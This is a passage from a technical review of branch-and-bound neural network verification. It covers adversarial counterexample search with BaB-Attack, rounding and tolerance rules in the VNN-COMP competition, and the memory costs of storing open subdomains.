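| E (CIFAR-10) | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 | 3 | 6 |
| F (CIFAR-10) | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 | 9 | 26 |

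BaB-Attack, the group's own method, found 88 counterexamples among 3,200 undecided images, while the first round of attacks had found 13,430. The first round therefore accounts for 99.3% of the known counterexamples, and would still account for 81% if every undecided image had one.

BaB-Attack searches over ReLU phases in two directions at once. From the root, it splits several ReLUs at a time, bounds all the resulting subdomains on a GPU and keeps a limited number of them. It chooses these at random, favouring those with the lowest bounds and excluding any it has proved safe. It then fixes the phases of the most promising subdomains and gives the remaining smaller problems to a mixed-integer solver.

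The search from the other direction starts with near misses, which are inputs where f is positive but close to 0. The method takes one of the best and records which ReLUs are on and off at that input. It keeps most of these phases fixed and frees those that vary most among the near misses. The solver then searches for an input with a lower value of f. If the result isn't a counterexample, the method adds it to the near misses.

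Because BaB-Attack drops subdomains without proving them safe, its failure to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Zhang and colleagues note that the search could be complete if it returned to those subdomains, but this would usually take too much time and memory.

Their ablation study tests how much the lower bounds help guide the search. On classifier A, choosing subdomains by their bounds found 16 counterexamples, compared with 8 for random choice. On classifier B, it found 6, compared with 4, and adding the search from near misses raised the total to 31. Low bounds therefore help to find counterexamples that attacks miss, although near misses were a much better guide on B.

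Part of the advantage over random choice may come from leaving out safe subdomains. With the published formula and default setting, a subdomain with a bound of −2 is only about 10% more likely to be picked first than one with a bound of −1.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that lowest-bound-first search, which they describe as typical of verifiers, produces a wide, shallow tree and is poorly suited to finding counterexamples. They designed BaB-Attack to go deep quickly, but the ablation doesn't include the lowest-bound-first order, so this claim remains untested.

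BaB-Attack took between 36 and 167 seconds on average when it succeeded, depending on the classifier. A gradient attack often takes a few seconds, so the researchers recommend trying simpler attacks first. Zhang says in a conference talk on the method, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, that α,β-CROWN includes BaB-Attack.

### When the answer depends on the arithmetic

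Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Two machines that add up a layer's terms in different orders may therefore compute slightly different outputs for the same network and input.

Rounding matters when f is close to 0 at the counterexample. The property "y is above −4" of the two-ReLU network is false only because y is exactly −4 at (2, 2). If rounding turned this value into −3.9999998, the only counterexample would appear to satisfy the property.

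In VNN-COMP, a tool that claims a violation must supply an input as proof. The organisers run that input through the network with a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and ignore any output values the tool reports.

In 2025, the organisers found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They therefore scored the contest twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing an error of 10⁻⁶. The choice had a large effect on how many wrong answers they recorded in the regular track:

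| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

Each tool was credited with the same number of counterexamples under both rules. All the extra wrong answers were claims that a property was true, which the organisers rejected once they accepted borderline counterexamples from other tools. SobolBox infers such claims from samples, so its claims were not proofs. The other four tools lost a total of 51 claimed proofs, and NNV dropped from fifth place to sixth.

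Some of those 51 proofs may have been correct. A tolerance changes the problem, so a property can be true as written and false once the rules permit a small error. Ladner and colleagues give this as the reason for new rules in 2026:

- The input must lie exactly within the allowed region, with no tolerance.
- If the output from ONNX Runtime violates the property exactly, the tool gets full points, and any tool that claimed a proof gets a penalty.
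- If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the result can't count against a claimed proof.

Two tools can therefore still give opposite answers and both score ten points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because ONNX Runtime also rounds its results and can't determine what the network would output in exact arithmetic.

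Invalid counterexamples can greatly lower a verifier's competition score. Agate had a bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples for submission. The organisers recorded 955 incorrect results for Agate, which finished last with a score of 0.

NeuralSAT received 86 penalties on SafeNLP and found 573 valid counterexamples. The total, 659, is close to the 662 false properties that α,β-CROWN found, so most of the penalties were probably for invalid or missing counterexamples to properties that were in fact false. The penalties reduced NeuralSAT's score on the benchmark to 0. If it had answered "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have finished third instead of fourth, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

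A valid counterexample earns ten points and an invalid one loses 150, so submitting raises a tool's expected score only if the input has more than a 93.75% chance of passing the check. The tool can largely remove the risk of a penalty by first running the input through the same version of ONNX Runtime, which takes a single forward pass.

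## Memory and the growth of the set of open subdomains

A run can also end without an answer because the verifier runs out of memory. Every open subdomain takes up memory until the verifier splits or discards it. The visiting order therefore affects memory use even on true properties, where it usually doesn't change the total number of subdomains.

### How large the frontier gets

Each split removes one subdomain from the frontier and adds two, and each discard removes one. At any point in the search, therefore,

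open subdomains = 1 + splits − discards.

When the property is true, the node selection orders usually differ only in how soon the verifier discards subdomains. Suppose the search tree is a full binary tree of depth d, and the verifier can discard nothing until it reaches level d.

Depth-first search makes d splits to reach the bottom of a tree of depth d, which leaves d + 1 subdomains open. The number open never exceeds that, because the search finishes each subtree before it starts the next. Breadth-first search makes all 2ᵈ − 1 splits before it discards any subdomain, so the number open grows to 2ᵈ.

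Lowest-bound-first search can behave like breadth-first or depth-first search. If every split raises the bound by the same amount, the shallowest subdomains always have the lowest bounds, so the search goes level by level and reaches 2ᵈ open subdomains at depth d. If one child of each split keeps its parent's bound and the other child's bound rises, the search goes straight down and reaches depth d with d + 1 subdomains open. On large networks, ABONN and Oliva's greedy variant rank subdomains mostly by their bounds, so the number they hold open can vary as widely. Both also store a few numbers for every subdomain they have split, because each walk down the tree starts at the root.

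These counts assume that a leaf stays on the frontier until the verifier selects it. A verifier that bounds new subdomains immediately and never stores the safe ones has lower maximums, d and 2ᵈ⁻¹.

With d = 20, the frontier holds at most 21 subdomains in depth-first order and up to 1,048,576 in breadth-first order. Depth-first frontiers stay small in practice too. The Reluplex run with 548,496 splits never had more than 50 of them nested, so at most 51 subdomains were open at once.

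### How much space a subdomain needs

The Wide network that Xu and colleagues tested has 6,244 ReLUs. If the verifier stores a 4-byte lower bound and a 4-byte upper bound for the input of each ReLU, one subdomain takes 6,244 × 2 × 4 = 49,952 bytes, or about 50 KB. At depth 20, depth-first search needs about 1 MB for its 21 subdomains, while breadth-first search needs about 52 GB.

Depth-first search also works in batches. If the verifier always takes the 200 newest subdomains, it leaves at most 200 behind at each level. The frontier then holds at most 200 × 21 = 4,200 subdomains, which take about 210 MB. On the full tree, the frontier holds 2,656 when the search first reaches the bottom, because the first eight levels each have fewer than 200 subdomains and the verifier leaves none behind there.

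A verifier may store more than the bounds. The next table gives the size of each item for the Wide network after 20 splits.

| Item | One subdomain | 1,048,576 subdomains |
|---|---|---|
| Two bounds per ReLU | 50 KB | 52 GB |
| One slope α per ReLU, for the output bound | 25 KB | 26 GB |
| Further slopes, for the bounds on hidden units | 82 KB | 86 GB |
| One multiplier β per split | 80 bytes | 84 MB |
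| Split history | 40 bytes | 42 MB |

The split history lists which ReLUs the verifier has split and whether each is on or off. With 6,244 ReLUs, each split needs 14 bits, so it fits in two bytes.

The third row applies only if the verifier also optimises the ranges of the hidden units. The network has layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 ReLUs. Bounds on the second layer depend on 4,096 slopes, and bounds on the third depend on 6,144. Lower and upper bounds use separate sets of slopes. The figure of 82 KB applies if all units in a layer share the same sets. If every unit had its own sets, a subdomain could need 72 MB. These figures for slopes are upper limits, because only unstable ReLUs need slopes.

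Splitting the input region takes far less storage. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) represents each subdomain by the lower and upper limits of every input. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so each subdomain takes ten numbers, or 40 bytes, and a million subdomains fit in about 40 MB.

### How fast the frontier grows

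The frontier can double in a round only if the verifier splits every subdomain in it. Once the frontier is larger than the batch, it grows by at most one batch per round. With a batch size of 400 and no discards, it takes 29 rounds to grow from 400 subdomains to 12,000. If the verifier discards 40% of new subdomains, the frontier grows by only 80 per round, so the same growth takes 145 rounds and 58,000 splits.

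A small improvement in the bounds can slow this growth considerably. If the verifier discards 45% of new subdomains instead of 40%, the frontier grows half as fast.

*Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* describes a verifier, BaDNB, that spends more time on each bound when splits become less effective. It compares a running average of how much each split raises the bound with the gain from the next tighter bounding setting, scaled down for the extra time. Suppose a split raises the bound by 0.01 on average, and the tighter setting raises it by 0.03 but takes twice as long. The scaled gain is 0.015, which is more than 0.01, so BaDNB switches. This is meant to save time, but tighter bounds also keep the set of open subdomains smaller.

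### Moving or shrinking the frontier

The simplest way to deal with full GPU memory is to keep the frontier in main memory and copy one batch at a time to the GPU. For the Wide network, the bounds for a batch of 200 take up 10 MB and those for its 400 children take up 20 MB. A connection that carries 10 GB per second moves both in 3 milliseconds. Xu and colleagues' verifier took about 2.8 seconds to process 400 branches on this network, so copying would have added about 0.1% to its running time.

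Main memory can also fill up. The 52 GB breadth-first frontier is more than three times the 16 GB available in the ABONN and Oliva experiments.

Disks hold more than memory but are much slower. The verifier of Marzari and colleagues calculates what share of the input region violates a property, so it can't stop at the first counterexample. It searches breadth-first, processing each level of the tree in parallel on a GPU. On three ACAS Xu networks, it took between 4 hours 35 minutes and 12 hours 21 minutes. Marzari and colleagues attribute these long times mainly to writing partial results to disk, which they did because memory was limited.

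Another option is to store only the split histories, which reduces the 52 GB to 42 MB. The verifier then has to recompute a subdomain's bounds before splitting it. It also loses the slopes, which may take longer to recover than the bounds. Xu and colleagues used 100 gradient steps to optimise the slopes at the root but at most 10 for each later subdomain. If 10 steps are enough only because the optimisation starts from the parent's slopes, a verifier that has deleted those slopes may need several times as many steps.

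BaDNB has little to recompute because it bounds the hidden units only at the root. All subdomains can share one 50 KB table of these bounds, and each needs to store only its own split history. The shared bounds are looser than freshly computed ones, so the search visits more subdomains. In BaDNB's experiments, the search was still faster overall because each subdomain took less time.

Bunel and colleagues used a similar shortcut with linear programming. For methods that don't need tight bounds on hidden units, they found it faster to build one solver model at the start and change its constraints for each subdomain. The verifier then doesn't have to store a separate model for every open subdomain.

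### Capping the frontier

Xu and colleagues capped the frontier at 12,000 subdomains because their GPU, a GTX 1080 Ti, has only 11 GB of memory. On the Wide network, storing 12,000 subdomains takes 0.6 GB for the bounds alone and 1.9 GB with both kinds of slopes. The cap therefore seems lower than the frontier alone would require, and the calculations for the current batch probably used much of the remaining memory.

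At the cap, their verifier has 12,000 linear programs to solve, and it would have to solve each in 0.3 seconds to finish within the one-hour limit. BaBSR, the solver-based baseline, took about 7.3 seconds per branch on the Wide network. Even if the linear program accounted for only a tenth of that time, solving 12,000 would take about 2.4 hours. A run that reaches the cap will therefore probably time out unless re-checking parents discards many subdomains at once.

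The published β-CROWN algorithm also has a cap, but it stops when it reaches the cap and returns the bounds computed so far. This avoids a crash, although the bounds may not be enough to determine whether the property holds.

### Changing the order when memory runs low

A verifier can also start in whatever order works best and switch to depth-first when memory is nearly full. The documentation of SCIP, a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer programs, describes such a design. Each visiting order has one priority for a standard mode and another for a memory-saving mode, and the solver uses the order with the highest priority in the current mode. The documentation's examples are best-estimate search for the standard mode and depth-first search for the memory-saving mode.

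By default, SCIP 7.0.0 changes mode when its memory use reaches 80% of the memory limit. But the default limit is more than eight million terabytes, so in practice the change never happens unless the user sets a lower limit.

With 16 GB of memory and the same 80% rule, a verifier running on the Wide network would switch to depth-first search with about 256,000 subdomains open, leaving room for another 64,000. Depth-first search in batches of 200 adds at most 200 open subdomains per level, so the verifier could go another 320 levels deeper before it ran out of memory.

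The change usually adds no subdomains when the property is true, but it brings the drawbacks of depth-first search. The verifier may get stuck in a subtree with no counterexample, and the global lower bound may stop improving. The verifier could limit both problems by returning to its original order once the frontier has shrunk.

### The memory needed to bound one subdomain

None of these remedies helps when the verifier runs out of memory while bounding a single subdomain. The verifier must store the network's weights, the slopes and the coefficients that bound propagation passes from layer to layer. Marzari and colleagues note that interval bounds need 2m numbers for a layer of m units, while linear bounds in terms of k inputs need 2mk. For a layer of 256 units and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, interval bounds take 2 KB and linear bounds take 1.6 MB.

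*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) tests two ways of dividing this memory between two GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds half of the weights and coefficients and does half of the arithmetic. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, this reduced peak memory per GPU from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB.

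Tensor parallelism also loosened the bounds on deeper networks, because this implementation uses interval arithmetic for some hidden units. On a six-layer MNIST network, the lower bound differed from the single-GPU result by as much as 792. Looser bounds lead to more splits, so a method that saves memory on each subdomain could still increase the number of open subdomains.

With fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores half of every weight matrix and assembles a full matrix only when it needs one. The bounds are the same as on one GPU. In tests without branch and bound, this reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on networks with wide layers.

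The second method saved nothing in branch and bound on another six-layer MNIST test. Each run lasted ten rounds.

| Batch size | Subdomains | Peak memory, one GPU | Peak memory, each of two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6,236 | 212 MB | 216 MB |
| 4,096 | 49,888 | 1,537 MB | 1,541 MB |

The weights take up only about 1.5 MB, so dividing them saves almost no memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute most of the memory use to the slopes α and suggest dividing those next. The table doesn't separate the batch's memory use from the frontier's, because the number of subdomains grew in proportion to the batch size. But even if all 49,888 subdomains had been open and on the GPU, storing two bounds per ReLU would have taken only 613 MB.

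The difference between the two kinds of memory is clearer for a large image classifier. The verifier proved the property without any splits, so the frontier never held more than one subdomain and no visiting order could have reduced peak memory. The peak was still 4.6 GB, with about 95 MB for the weights and more than 4 GB for the slopes.

When many subdomains share a batch, the easiest way to save memory is to make the batch smaller. Reducing the batch size from 4,096 to 512 cut peak memory to about a seventh. Peak memory therefore depends partly on settings, so comparisons can be misleading. In early tests, Vorobyov and Ilyushin's second method appeared to have a 27-fold advantage. They traced this to settings such as automatic batch enlargement, which had been active only in the single-GPU runs, so the two versions were doing different amounts of work.

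### Whether memory or time ends a run

Papers rarely report how often a verifier runs out of memory. In solver-based verifiers, the open subdomains are unlikely to fill the memory, as a rough calculation shows. Bunel and colleagues allowed each run 20 GB and, in most experiments, two hours. On a sample of ACAS Xu properties, their methods took 1.7 to 2.1 seconds per subdomain, so they could process at most about 4,300 subdomains in two hours. With 300 ReLUs, the bounds for all of these subdomains would take about 10 MB. Bunel and colleagues describe the failures on the hardest ACAS Xu properties as timeouts, which is consistent with this estimate.

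GPU verifiers can fill memory much faster. Wang and colleagues' verifier averaged about 1,760 branches per second on the Base network. The next table shows how large the frontier could get at that speed if each subdomain stores two bounds for each of the network's 3,172 ReLUs.

| Length of run | Subdomains created | Frontier if none are discarded | Frontier if 40% are discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
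| 2.5 minutes (competition average) | 260,000 | 3.3 GB | 0.7 GB |
| 1 hour | 6.3 million | 80 GB | 16 GB |

Most competition runs on networks of this size are therefore likely to time out before the frontier fills the memory. In runs of an hour or more, memory can run out first, especially if the verifier keeps the frontier on the GPU or also stores the slopes. Very large networks can exhaust the memory before the first split.

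Some timeouts of Xu and colleagues' verifier may really be due to limited memory, since a run that reached the cap and spent the rest of its hour on linear programs would be listed as a timeout. A run needed at least 12,000 branches to reach the cap. Runs averaged 2,589 branches on the easy Base properties and 1,439 on the Deep network, so at most 22% of the former and 12% of the latter can have reached it. The averages for the hard Base properties and the Wide network were far above 12,000, so the cap could have affected many more runs there.

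The main loop that Zhou and colleagues published for BICCOS likewise ends only when no open subdomains remain or time runs out, and it has no separate outcome for running out of memory. Recording the largest number of open subdomains in each run, and the memory they used, would show how often memory was the real limit.
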